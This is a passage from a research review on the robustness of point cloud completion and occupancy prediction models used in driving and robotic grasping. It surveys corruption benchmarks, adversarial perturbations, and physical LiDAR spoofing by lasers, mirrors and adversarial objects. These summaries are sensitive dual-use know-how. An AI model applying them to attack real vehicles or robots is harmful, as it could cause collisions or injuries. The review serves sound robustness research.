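The left-hand term rewards clean-path features for resembling those of the clean scan, and the right-hand term penalises them for resembling noisy-path features. Tesema and colleagues call this classification, but the module computes a new clean and a new noisy version of every feature rather than accepting or rejecting individual patches. Some influence of a bad patch can therefore still reach the decoder.

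The module alone does not provide robustness. After training on clean scans only, DWCNet did no better than AdaPoinTr with nearby objects or walls, and its average error under scaling was 273.6. A few extreme outputs probably account for most of that figure, since the squared and unsquared averages together imply that some output points were more than 50 units away, although the objects are only about one unit wide. Fine-tuning reduced the error under scaling to 8.7.

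After fine-tuning, DWCNet's error was 5 to 7 percent lower than AdaPoinTr's under every corruption and 5 percent lower on clean scans. This uniform improvement suggests a generally better network more than a specific ability to remove noise. In a separate test with 200 training epochs (passes through the training data), the module lowered the error on combined corruptions from 13.4 to 10.3. But when Tesema and colleagues fine-tuned AdaPoinTr for the main comparison, it reached 10.3 without the module, so part of this gain may come from faster learning.

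The noisy path seems to contribute little. The error was 10.255 with the clean path alone and 10.263 with the full module. In a longer run, however, the term that pushes the two sets of features apart reduced the error slightly, from 9.99 to 9.75.

Tesema and colleagues ran the networks on 80 real scans of chairs, tables, desks and sofas from ScanObjectNN and compared the results by eye. Most existing networks treated clutter as part of the object and failed to complete the chairs' legs. DWCNet's results looked cleaner, but the scans have no true complete shapes against which to measure error. The test also isn't fully independent, because the corruptions in the training data imitate flaws in ScanObjectNN scans.

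Later work suggests that the problem remains open. *Self-Supervised Point Cloud Completion based on Multi-View Augmentations* (2025) reports that supervised networks generalise poorly to real scans because of their synthetic training data, and *LaS-Comp* (2026) lists extremely noisy inputs as a weakness of its method. In *PQDT*, Wu, Nawotki and Garcke (2026) train one network to complete point clouds, remove noise and correct distorted shapes. The network keeps more of the scanned points when the scan is reliable and relies more on learned shapes when it is not. An attacker might try to exploit this by making altered points look reliable, a possibility Wu and colleagues do not discuss.

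### Missing points as a possible attack

In the CPCCD test, deleting up to a third of the points raised the error by no more than about 2 percent for any network. These networks learn to fill gaps during training. *Inferring Occluded Geometry Improves Performance when Retrieving an Object from Dense Clutter* (2019), a robotics paper, hid one quadrant of each view and found that training on such views greatly improved completion. *Cascaded Refinement Network for Point Cloud Completion* (2020) reports that error rises gradually as the share of missing points grows from 20 to 70 percent.

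In these experiments, the choice of missing points doesn't depend on how the network responds, whereas an attacker would look for the points whose absence does the most harm. Deleting points also has an advantage over moving them, because it leaves no outliers. To an inspector, the result looks like the many other gaps in the scan, and a filter that deletes suspicious points can't restore missing ones. An attacker with digital access can delete any point, but one without it would have to cover part of the object or interfere with the sensor.

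Early work on classifiers found that deliberate removal of points reduced accuracy far more than random removal. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, targeted the critical points, which determine the features after max pooling. They deleted these points one at a time whenever this lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and put back any whose removal turned out to be unnecessary. PointNet classified 82.5 percent of a sample of ModelNet40 shapes correctly. Its accuracy fell to 79.4 percent after random removal of a quarter of the points, and to 17.9 percent after deliberate removal. On objects cut from real LiDAR scans, the gap was smaller, with 72.5 percent accuracy after random removal and 49.5 percent after deliberate removal.

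Later attacks on classifiers move fewer points. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100 percent success rate from moving a small set of points that reinforce each other's effect.

PCN also uses max pooling, so it too has critical points. But when one is deleted, the point with the next-highest value replaces it, which may change the completed shape only slightly even where a deletion would flip a classifier's label. Completion networks are also trained on incomplete point clouds. The classifier result is therefore a reason to run the test on completion networks, but it doesn't predict the outcome. A limited search in October 2026 found no worst-case removal test on a completion network.

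Such a test would take little computation. *Self-Supervised Point Cloud Completion via Inpainting* (2021) divided each scan into eight regions and removed up to three of them to imitate occlusion. There are only 92 ways to remove one, two or three regions, so the test could try them all on every scan and report the largest error next to the average, without computing any gradients.

The results would need careful interpretation because some deletions destroy information that no network could recover. If an attacker deletes every point on a lamp's decorative knots, a smooth pole is a reasonable completion. A large error would be a stronger sign of a flaw in the network if the shape were still obvious to a person after the deletion, or if other networks handled the same deletion well.

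### From random corruption to optimised perturbations

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because a scan has so many coordinates. A PointCA scan has 3,072, so a small displacement in a random direction typically changes the error by about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1/55, as much as a displacement of the same total length in the most harmful direction. This estimate assumes that the error changes in proportion to the displacement, which is not true for large displacements, but it is consistent with the weak effect of the random-noise control in the PointCA test.

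Noise tests on completion networks reveal little about attacks. *ESCAPE* (2024), for example, reports that its network's error rose only from 10.58 to 10.99 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.004, but an attacker could concentrate the same amount of movement in the most harmful direction.

Training on corrupted scans might still make attacks harder. A network trained to ignore a wall may also give less weight to stray points. But CPCCD's jitter displaces only a few points, in random directions, while an attack can move many points together. Adversarial training instead uses perturbations optimised against the network.

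The search also found no attack on DWCNet. In principle, its module would not prevent a gradient-based attack, because gradients can pass through self-attention. An attacker could target the module directly by altering a chair scan until its clean-path features match those of a table, and the decoder would then receive features resembling those of a clean table. The module was trained to bring corrupted features closer to those of the same object's clean scan, but only for random corruptions.

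A fair test would attack DWCNet and AdaPoinTr after the same fine-tuning, with the same movement limits, and compare their S-NRE. It should also include AdaPoinTr without fine-tuning, to separate the effect of the module from that of the corrupted training data.

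## Where navigation and scene understanding systems use completion

Robots and vehicles can use completion at several stages, from planning a grasp on one object to predicting all the space around a car. PointCA attacked networks that complete single objects, and none of the attack studies or benchmarks described so far documents a product that uses such a network. For driving, researchers more often complete the whole scene, a task called occupancy prediction. Bad weather, camera failures and miscalibration reduce its accuracy considerably, but a limited search in October 2026 found no adversarial attack on it.

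### Four places for completion

A robot picking up a mug sees only the front of it, but a two-finger gripper has to close on both sides. A completion network can supply the missing side, and a grasp planner then chooses where to put the fingers. The robotics paper on retrieving an object from dense clutter, cited in the previous section for its occlusion training, applies the same idea to a pile of objects, predicting their hidden parts to help a robot retrieve the target.

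Completion can also help a 3D object detector, which draws boxes around cars and pedestrians. If the network adds points to sparsely scanned objects before the detector runs, false points can shift a box or create a new one. Completion can also run after the boxes are drawn. When Yuan and colleagues tested PCN on real LiDAR data, they cut out the points inside each car's labelled box and completed only those. Completion can then distort a car but can't add one where there is no box.

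LiDAR scene completion fills in a whole street instead of one object. LMSCNet, for example, takes LiDAR data and outputs a grid of cells, or voxels, each either empty or labelled with a class such as road or car. On SemanticKITTI, a common dataset for this task, the grid extends 51.2 metres ahead of the vehicle and has about 2.1 million cells, each 20 centimetres wide.

Occupancy prediction produces the same kind of grid, usually from cameras alone or from cameras and LiDAR. *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* (2026) treats occupancy prediction and semantic scene completion as the same task. *TFusionOcc* (2026) presents a driving model that combines six camera images with ten LiDAR sweeps. *AdaOcc* (2026) applies occupancy prediction to indoor robots, where the grid is smaller and finer.

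| Use | Example | Input | Output | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Retrieval from clutter | Partial view of a pile | Full shapes of the objects | Grasp or motion planner |
| Object detection | PCN on LiDAR cars | Points inside a car's box | Points over the whole car | Tracker or path planner |
| LiDAR scene completion | LMSCNet | LiDAR data | Grid of labelled cells | Path planner |
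| Occupancy prediction for driving | TFusionOcc | Six images, ten LiDAR sweeps | 200 × 200 × 16 labelled cells | Forecasting model or path planner |
| Occupancy prediction indoors | AdaOcc | 3D points from depth images | 60 × 60 × 36 labelled cells of 8 cm | Robot motion planner |

The last column shows what the output is used for. Most of the driving tests described here only scored the output, so they measure the grid's accuracy, not how a vehicle would behave.

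### Prototypes, released code and products

All the systems in the table are research prototypes. Some researchers have released software that others can run, including PCN's code and trained weights. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) link to public code for their occupancy method in *Semantic Causality-Aware Vision-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction*. Four of them work for the company COWAROBOT, which shows commercial interest but does not show that a product uses the method.

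There is less evidence that object-level networks are used in practice. Tesema and colleagues name applications for them but cite only other research papers in support, and do not describe a deployed system.

Occupancy prediction is closer to what a vehicle needs, but the review *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* calls it an emerging task. Speed is one obstacle. BEVDetOcc, the basic model that Chen and colleagues tested, takes 125 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. A car travelling at 54 km/h covers almost two metres in that time. *DA-Occ* (2025) reports 14.8 frames per second, or 68 milliseconds per frame, but in a simulation of the smaller computers that vehicles carry.

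None of these papers documents a product, but companies could use such methods without publishing them.

### From completed objects to occupied cells

PCN receives points and outputs points. A camera-based occupancy model first has to work out where in space the content of each pixel belongs. Chen and colleagues describe how BEVDetOcc does this:

1. An image network computes features for each region of the six camera images.
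2. The model divides the distance from the camera into intervals and estimates the probability that the surface lies in each.
3. It copies the region's features into every interval, weighted by that probability.
4. The camera's position, angle and optics determine which cell each copy lands in.
5. A 3D network spreads the features to neighbouring cells and assigns every cell a class or "empty".

Most of the completion happens in the last step, because measured or estimated depth gives only the visible surface. Chen and colleagues scored 44.5 when they replaced the estimated depths with LiDAR measurements. The score rose to 50.5 when they instead used the true labels to place each region's features in every cell of the same class along its line of sight, including hidden cells. Accurate depth for the visible surface is therefore not enough to fill in what lies behind it.

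These scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), in percent. For one class, let $TP$ be the number of cells that the model assigns to it correctly, $FP$ the number it assigns wrongly, and $FN$ the number it misses. Then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

and mIoU is the average over all classes. Researchers also report a plain IoU that ignores the classes and checks only whether each cell is occupied.

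IoU doesn't distinguish false surfaces from missing ones. If 100 cells are occupied, a model that finds 80 of them and adds 20 false ones has an IoU of 80/120, or 67 percent. A model that finds 67 and adds none has the same score. The first model's false cells might make a car brake unnecessarily, and the second model's missing cells might make it hit something.

LiDAR is better than cameras at locating surfaces in the grid but worse at classifying them. In the comparison in *TFusionOcc*, the LiDAR model LMSCNet has a higher IoU than the camera model SurroundOcc (36.6 against 31.5) but a lower mIoU (14.9 against 20.3). TFusionOcc uses both sensors and reaches an IoU of 47.0 and an mIoU of 31.5.

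The coarse cells could make it harder for small attacks to affect the output. If an attack moves a surface by 5 centimetres, the surface crosses into another 40-centimetre cell only about one time in eight. In an indoor grid with 8-centimetre cells, most such shifts would move the surface into another cell. Using ten LiDAR sweeps might also help, since an attacker who alters one leaves the other nine intact.

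The two approaches overlap in AdaOcc, which predicts 3D points with class scores before sorting them into cells. Its training error for these points is similar to the Chamfer distance, so PointCA's objective could apply to them almost unchanged. AdaOcc then averages the scores of up to ten points per cell. It also fills small holes, which might repair small gaps that an attacker creates.

### Bad weather and failed sensors

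In *OccStress*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested occupancy models with eight kinds of image corruption, such as darkness, snow and camera failure, and eight kinds of LiDAR corruption, such as fog and missing beams. Each corrupted score in the table is the average mIoU over all corruptions of that type. For models that use both sensors, they corrupted only one sensor at a time.

| Model | Sensors | Dataset | Clean | Corrupted images | Corrupted LiDAR |
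|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOcc | Cameras | nuScenes | 44.0 | 27.7 | – |
| STCOcc | Cameras | nuScenes | 41.7 | 30.2 | – |
| FusionOcc | Both | nuScenes | 45.4 | 31.2 | 42.2 |
| SDGOcc | Both | nuScenes | 51.6 | 35.4 | 42.6 |
| EFFOcc | Both | Waymo | 49.6 | 44.7 | 39.6 |

ALOcc is the most accurate camera model on clean images, but STCOcc is more accurate on corrupted ones. Snow reduces ALOcc's score to 9.6 and STCOcc's to 21.1. As with object completion, accuracy on clean data doesn't predict robustness.

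A second sensor helps, but whether the camera or the LiDAR matters more depends on the model and the dataset. SDGOcc's score falls more when the images are corrupted, and dropping camera frames cuts it by more than half, to 24.3. EFFOcc's score falls more when the LiDAR is corrupted, and fog reduces it to 29.8. An attacker would therefore have to know which sensor the model relies on more.

*TFusionOcc* reports that its model is robust to crashed cameras and lost frames, but loses 10 to 11 percent of its mIoU under motion blur and 14 to 15 percent under snow in the images. The paper explains that the model can easily ignore a missing image and rely on LiDAR, whereas a blurred or speckled image still contributes features, some of them wrong. An attack also produces an input that looks usable but is wrong, so the blur and snow results are probably a better guide to attacks than the results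 for missing images. SDGOcc's large losses from dropped frames show that not every fusion model ignores missing images so easily.

*M²-Occ* (2026) examined the loss of a single camera. Without the rear view, the mIoU of TPVFormer, a camera-based model, fell from 47.8 to 40.7. In the same situation, the paper's method for missing views raised another model's IoU from 23.5 to 27.9 and its score on road surface from 28.1 to 34.2, but lowered its IoU for pedestrians from 8.7 to 6.0. A better overall score can evidently come from large surfaces while predictions for pedestrians, who most need protection, get worse.

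Low scores for pedestrians are common even without corruption. On SemanticKITTI, the best version of the method proposed in *VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an IoU of 65.1 for road and 3.9 for people. The method uses only images, and with small objects a shift of one or two cells can eliminate the overlap completely. Still, a planner that relied only on the predicted grid would often have the wrong position or shape for a pedestrian, even without an attack.

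### Miscalibration and unfamiliar objects

The fourth step in the list above assumes that the vehicle knows exactly where each camera points. If a camera's assumed direction is off by one degree, an object 40 metres away is placed about 0.7 metres to the side of its true position, which is nearly two cells. Vibration, a minor collision or a careless repair could cause such an error without affecting the images.

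Chen and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to the camera parameters. BEVDetOcc's mIoU fell from 37.1 to 25.1, and ALOcc's from 40.1 to 31.3. BEVDetOcc's score for the eight classes of movable objects nearly halved, but its plain IoU fell only from 70.4 to 64.4. The model still predicted roughly how much of the space was occupied, but was much less accurate about which cells belonged to which objects.

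Chen and colleagues' method, which learns to correct the camera parameters, reduced the drop to 2.8 points for BEVDetOcc and 1.3 for ALOcc. But they added the noise in both training and testing, so these figures don't show how well the correction would handle a camera that shifts after training, which is the more likely problem on the road.

Unfamiliar objects are harder to test because the grid has a fixed list of classes. A model that has never seen an overturned trailer may label it as something else or leave its cells empty. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProOOD* that existing methods are susceptible to such objects and may fail to detect them, and they propose a way to flag them in the grid. A wrong label may matter less to a planner than an empty cell, since a car should avoid a solid object whatever its class.

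The training data can also contain false surfaces. *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* includes a test with labels in which moving objects leave trails. A model trained on such labels could learn to predict occupied cells behind a car where the road is clear. Because the noise is in the training labels, the test provides little evidence about the effects of a noisy sensor.

### Attacks on related driving systems

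The closest evidence about attacks comes from detectors that predict 3D boxes from camera images. Many of them project image features into a map of the surroundings in much the same way as occupancy models. For instance, the occupancy model BEVDetOcc is based on the detector BEVDet.

*SABER* (2025) designed 3D objects that disrupt such detectors when placed in a scene. Any large object blocks the view behind it, so the paper first inserted a plain grey cylinder and then replaced it with the optimised object. The difference between the two results isolates the effect of the attack. *SABER* reports that mean average precision, the standard measure of detection accuracy, fell by 55.6 percent when the attacker had full access to the models. A test of occupancy models would need the same control.

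*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) does the reverse, using patterns that look like part of the road surface to a human driver but make camera-based detectors report objects that aren't there. The paper reports digital and physical tests and names emergency braking as a possible result. The same patterns might make an occupancy model mark the cells above them as occupied, but this would depend on features that the two kinds of model may not share.

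For some models, adding a surface should be easier than removing one. TFusionOcc represents the scene with thousands of small shapes, and the probability that a cell is occupied is

$$p=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability contributed by shape $i$. If three shapes each contribute 0.5, the cell has a probability of 0.875, and removing one of them still leaves 0.75. To empty the cell, an attacker has to suppress all three. To fill an empty cell, a single shape with a probability of 0.9 is enough. TFusionOcc offers some protection against false surfaces from the cameras, because it discards camera-based starting positions that are too far from any LiDAR-based one. It moves the shapes afterwards, though, so this doesn't rule out a false surface elsewhere.

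Using two sensors doesn't prevent an attack that alters both. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang et al., 2025) found that attacks on camera-LiDAR models almost always succeeded when they perturbed every input. Such attacks require digital access to both data streams or a way to manipulate both sensors at once, which is much harder outdoors.

### How an error reaches the planner

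An error in the grid may pass through another model before it reaches the planner. Zheng and colleagues gave the outputs of occupancy models to five forecasting models, which predict how the grid will change over the next three seconds. The most accurate, GenieDrive, had an mIoU of 42.6 with the true past and present grids, 17.8 with grids that STCOcc predicted from clean images, and 15.8 with grids from corrupted images. Ordinary prediction errors therefore lowered the score far more than the corruption did, so an attacker would be adding error to a forecast that is already quite inaccurate.

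Earlier frames did little to correct a bad current one. When Zheng and colleagues corrupted only the current grid, the forecasts lost 17 to 23 percent of their mIoU on average, compared with at most 1.2 percent when they corrupted the oldest grid that all the models use. These corruptions were artificial and severe. In one forecasting model, the errors that occupancy models make on clean data had 17 to 51 percent as much effect. However, an attacker can concentrate an error in the vehicle's path, whereas both kinds of error in this test could occur anywhere in the scene.

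In *FreeOcc* (2026), with inaccurate timestamps and 30 percent of frames missing, two forecasting models, OccWorld and ViDAR, produced broken surfaces and clusters of occupied cells where nothing existed. These are selected examples from a paper that proposes a competing model, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

Neither study connected a planner, so the effect on driving has to be estimated. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop. If a false surface appears 20 metres ahead, the planner has to brake hard immediately. If the surface disappears half a second later, the car has already slowed by 3 metres per second for no reason, and the driver behind may not have reacted in time.

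If the grid omits a real obstacle 25 metres ahead for the same half second, the car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. It then has 17.5 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 4 metres per second (14 km/h). With a correct grid, it would have stopped more than 6 metres short.

This assumes that the planner uses only the predicted grid. Several other modules could mask the error:

- **A detector that reads the raw LiDAR scan** can still find the omitted obstacle, because the laser returns from it are still there.
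- **A free-space map** records which cells the laser beams passed through. If beams reached the road beyond the false surface, the space in between must be empty.
- **An emergency braking system with its own radar** doesn't depend on the grid at all.

The first two would handle PointCA's altered scans fairly easily, because they read only the scan and the large error is in the completed shape. This protection is weaker in a camera-only car, where the detector may share an image network with the occupancy model and make the same mistake. It disappears if an attacker uses LiDAR spoofing to remove returns from the scan.

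Completion adds the most information about regions the sensor cannot see, but raw measurements cannot correct its errors there, so other modules are least able to check it. For example, no beam reaches the space behind a parked van, so a free-space map marks it as unknown and a cautious planner slows the car. If an occupancy model wrongly predicts that the space is empty, and the planner relies on this prediction, the car may pass the van too fast to stop for a pedestrian.

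Grasping has the same weakness because the robot needs to know the shape of the object's hidden side. Geometry PointCA raised PCN's average error from about 0.01 to 0.042. If one unit is the width of the object, the error for an object 20 centimetres wide grows from about 2 to 8 millimetres, and is larger in some places. The planner may lower a finger onto the object instead of behind it if the completed rear surface is too close, or reject a grasp that would have worked if the surface is so far away that the object seems too wide for the gripper.

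A collision check against the raw depth image would catch an error on the front of the object but not on the back. Touch or force sensors in the fingers could stop the movement on contact, which might prevent damage, but the grasp would still fail. If the robot can move its camera, a second view from the side would be better, because it would measure much of the surface that the network otherwise has to predict.

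## Physical experiments on LiDAR sensors

PointCA alters a scan after the sensor has recorded it. An attacker who can't access the data would have to cause the same change by shining light at the sensor or placing objects in the scene. Researchers have used both methods to make real LiDAR units report nonexistent obstacles and miss actual ones, in one case on a car travelling at 60 km/h. But none of the experiments described below moved individual points by chosen amounts of a few centimetres, as PointCA requires, and none passed the altered scan to a completion network.

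### PointCA's perturbation in centimetres

Hu and colleagues report that the Chamfer distance between altered and clean scans stays below 0.01. If an object is scaled to span 2 units, so that it just fits inside a sphere of radius 1, a distance of 0.01 is 5 millimetres on a chair 1 metre tall and about 2.3 centimetres on a car 4.5 metres long. If the object spans 1 unit, these distances double.

These figures assume the unsquared distance, CD-P. If 0.01 is instead a squared CD-T value, each direction contributes about 0.005, and the typical distance is the square root of that, 0.07 units, or 3.5 centimetres on the chair and 16 centimetres on the car.

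Manufacturers typically quote a range accuracy of 1 to 3 centimetres for LiDAR units like those used in these experiments. If the reported distances are unsquared, the average change to the chair is smaller than the sensor's error, and the change to the car is about equal to it. An inspector could hardly tell from the size of either change alone that anything was wrong.

The pattern of the point shifts is much harder to produce than their size. Ordinary range errors are mostly random, and in the PointCA tests random noise did little to steer the output. The attack instead shifts almost every point that affects the output, and it chooses the direction of each shift. Individual points can also slide further than the Chamfer distance suggests. At $\eta=2.5$, the dense point in the earlier worked example can move up to 4.4 centimetres on the chair and 20 centimetres on the car.

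Light takes 33 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to travel 5 millimetres and back, so an attacker with a laser would have to time false pulses about that precisely, separately for each beam. Even perfect timing would not reproduce PointCA's scan, because false light changes the measured distance along a beam but not the beam's direction. A point can therefore only move towards or away from the sensor, not sideways along a surface that faces it. The attacker would have to optimise the perturbation again under this restriction, and the result might be weaker or easier to see.

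### Results on real sensors

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) aimed lasers from the roadside at a moving car's LiDAR. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors in a car park and on an adjacent road. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected false walls to mislead software that estimates a robot's position.

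| Study | Attack | Distance and speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Laser adds points | Car at 60 km/h | At least 1,000 false points |
| Sato and colleagues | Laser removes points | Up to 20 m away, 60 km/h | At least 96% success |
| Sato and colleagues | Laser removes points, adapted to newer sensors | Up to 40 m away, moving car | 100% success |
| Yahia and colleagues | Mirror hides a traffic cone | Cone 4 m ahead, car stationary | No points from the cone in any run |
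| Yahia and colleagues | Mirror creates an obstacle | Approach from 20 m at 8 km/h | Detector reports a car with up to 74% confidence |
| Nagata and colleagues | Laser adds moving walls | Indoors, mobile sensor rig | Position error of 3 m or more in nearly all runs |

In the removal tests, "up to" 20 or 40 metres means the attack began further away and kept working until the car was that close. The device could aim at the car from 110 metres. In the earlier work that Sato and colleagues surveyed, no attack had a range above 15 metres, and the fastest target moved at 5 km/h.

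Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a car-sized obstacle and crashed into a mock car. According to their project page, the removal test ran at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. Removal attacks have therefore worked at high speed and under autonomous control, but not in the same test.

### False points in a chosen shape

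Point injection comes closest to what PointCA needs, because the attacker chooses where the points appear. The number of points is no longer the main limit. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites 140 injected points for *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), 4,200 for the PLA-LiDAR attack of 2023, and 16,000 for PhantomLidar, a 2025 attack that uses electromagnetic interference. PLA-LiDAR's points would be enough to replace a PointCA scan four times over, and they made two older detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, report false objects in 51 to 98 percent of cases.

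However, a detector can classify many arrangements of points as a car, so these rates don't measure how close each point came to its intended position. To reproduce an optimised scan, an attacker would need to place each point within a few centimetres of its target.

To inject a chosen shape, an attacker must also know where the LiDAR is pointing at every moment. Newer units randomise the timing of their pulses, and some add a signature (pulse fingerprinting) that helps them reject light from other sources. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, names both features as obstacles to injecting chosen patterns. Sato and colleagues consider synchronisation with such units virtually impossible, but tested injection because some vehicles may still carry older ones.

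In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that spoofing devices cover a narrow range of angles and that false objects closer than 5 metres are still difficult to create against modern sensors. A robot grasping a mug works at much shorter distances and often uses a depth camera instead of LiDAR, so these driving experiments provide little evidence about grasping.

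### Missing points

Removing points is the greater threat to newer sensors, because the attacker doesn't have to place points precisely. The basic attack floods the sensor with light pulses, and randomizing the sensor's pulse timing doesn't stop it. Pulse fingerprinting weakens it, so Sato and colleagues developed an adapted version that uses partial knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. On all three commercial units they tested, it removed more than 96 percent of the points in a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. They argue that manufacturers can't easily switch to a more complex fingerprint, because it would either need more laser power, which eye safety limits, or shorten the sensor's range.

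At 20 metres, a 20-degree sector is 7 metres wide, which is longer than a car. The attacker therefore erases a whole region and can't choose which points on an object disappear. If all of a car's points are gone, a network that completes single objects has no input, and the failure happens earlier, when the detector misses the car. A scene completion or occupancy model would still receive the rest of the street and might fill the gap with empty road, but none of these studies tested such a model.

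The erased region may contain noise instead of being empty. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the scan under the basic attack as nearly random noise. It recovers the scene from the sensor's full waveform, the light signal before the sensor converts it into points. This is the closest work to reconstruction under a physical attack, but the model doesn't complete a partial point cloud.

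### Mirrors and adversarial objects

A mirror can hide an object by reflecting the LiDAR's beams away. It can also make a false object appear in the scan, because the sensor records the reflection of a real surface as if that surface were behind the mirror.

Yahia and colleagues hid a 50-centimetre-tall traffic cone behind a 60-by-40-centimetre mirror. They tested four mirror angles, with two ten-second runs at each. With the mirror in place, Autoware marked the space as free, whereas a board of the same size would have hidden the cone but shown up as an obstacle itself.

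In the phantom tests, a larger mirror produced a denser cluster of false points. With two mirror tiles, the detector classified the cluster as an unknown object. With four tiles, it detected a car with 65 percent confidence, which rose to 74 percent with six. The test car, driven by Autoware at 8 km/h, stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. Collisions occurred only in a simulator, where a following car failed to brake in time.

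Yahia and colleagues also show false obstacles in Autoware's occupancy grid. Autoware builds this grid from measured returns over several frames rather than predicting it with an occupancy network, so the test doesn't show how such a network would extend the false surface into hidden space. A mirror phantom could be a convincing input for an occupancy network because its points copy a real surface. If a mirror showed the side of a parked car, nothing in the geometry would stop the network from completing it. But the attacker can copy only nearby surfaces, and the phantom's position changes with the mirror's angle and the approaching car's position.

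Attackers can also build a solid object whose shape disrupts perception. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes one that, when placed on a vehicle's roof, hid the entire vehicle from LiDAR perception with an 80 percent success rate. Both mirrors and solid objects return the sensor's own pulses, so random timing and fingerprinting are unlikely to reject them.

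Testing such an object on a completion network would require redefining the true shape to include the object, since it is really there. Only changes to the rest of the shape should count as errors.

### Errors in a robot's position

Many robots estimate their position by aligning each new scan with earlier ones. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reported the first real-world spoofing attack on this process during long-distance travel. Such attacks worked mainly in places with few distinct surfaces, because scenes with more of them give the software many correct points to align. Nagata and colleagues overcame this limitation by moving a false wall towards and away from the sensor. In simulations of an urban campus, their attack caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 percent of trials, compared with 22.8 percent for a static wall.

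Nagata and colleagues tested the attack indoors on a real sensor, an older Velodyne VLP-16, and reported a success rate of nearly 100 percent. That rate comes from 100 runs on the same recorded data with different random seeds, not from 100 separate physical attacks. They expect the attack to be less effective against newer LiDAR units with random timing or pulse signatures.

Position errors could also affect completion. An occupancy model that combines several LiDAR sweeps needs an estimate of the vehicle's motion to align them. If the estimated position drifts between sweeps, the same wall can appear twice in the combined input.

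### ATLAS: simulated attacks on driving sequences

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Temporal LiDAR Attack Suite, applies laser attacks to recorded scans instead of real sensors. Zhang, Panse and colleagues took 195 driving sequences of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset and altered them in twelve ways, producing more than 460,000 scans. The attacks switch on and off every 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds.

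For injection, they copied the LiDAR points of recorded vehicles into other scenes, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car. The phantom vehicle had between 100 and 1,000 points and either kept pace with the car or stayed at a fixed place on the road. The program also deleted points that would be hidden from a real sensor. For removal, it deleted 100 percent of the points in a 20-degree sector aimed at a real vehicle, or 90 percent in a 60-degree sector, based on rates measured by Sato and colleagues.

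The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The injection column covers phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place on the road. Clean accuracy is mean average precision, in percent.

| Detector | Type | Clean accuracy | Injection | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One scan | 65.7 | 32 | 100 | 77 |
| CenterFormer | One scan | 69.9 | 34 | 100 | 73 |
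| DSVT | One scan | 74.0 | 37 | 100 | 71 |
| PHiM | Streaming, processes each scan in sectors | 68.7 | 33 | 99 | 74 |
| LoGoNet | Camera and LiDAR | 68.6 | 37 | 100 | 68 |
| CenterPoint-4f | Four scans | 69.1 | 45 | 94 | 59 |
| MSF-4f | Four scans | 74.7 | 46 | 100 | 53 |
| MSF-8f | Eight scans | 74.4 | 54 | 99 | 54 |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50 | 99 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with higher clean accuracy tend to resist removal attacks better but are more likely to detect phantoms as real objects. Combining several scans seems to matter more than accuracy. DSVT is nearly as accurate as MSF-8f, but it detected only 37 percent of the phantoms, while MSF-8f detected 54 percent. When CenterPoint used four scans instead of one, the success rate of injection rose from 32 to 45 percent, and that of removal at 60 degrees fell from 77 to 59 percent.

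The table may understate the danger of injection attacks and overstate that of removal attacks because of how success is defined. An injection succeeds only if the detector's box overlaps the intended one with an IoU of at least 0.7, so a poorly placed box counts as a failure even though a planner might still brake for it. A removal succeeds if no box reaches the same threshold, even when the detector has found the vehicle and only placed the box inaccurately.

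Detectors that combine scans still depend mostly on the newest one. With a 40-degree removal sector, CenterPoint-4f missed the target in about 47 percent of cases when only the newest of its four scans was attacked, compared with about 15 percent when only the other three were attacked. An occupancy model that uses ten sweeps, such as TFusionOcc, is therefore less likely to be safe just because nine of them are intact.

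Zhang and colleagues attribute the detector's weakness to injection to a common training method, in which developers paste recorded objects into other scenes to give it more examples. ATLAS creates its phantoms in much the same way. A phantom made with a real laser would probably resemble the training examples less, so the simulated success rates could be too high.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking, which keeps a running estimate of which space is occupied and compares it with each new scan. Adding it to PHiM lowered the success rate of removal attacks at 60 degrees from 87 to 82 percent, but raised the success rate of injection attacks in five of six settings. The module is the closest ATLAS comes to completion, but it works inside a detector and doesn't output a completed surface. All nine models in the main test are detectors. They leave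 validation with real spoofing hardware to future work.

### LiDAR-SHIELD: software for testing models

*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) comes with released software that lets developers attack their own models. The model stays in its usual software environment and exchanges scans, outputs and gradients with the attack program, so developers don't have to adapt the attack code to each network.

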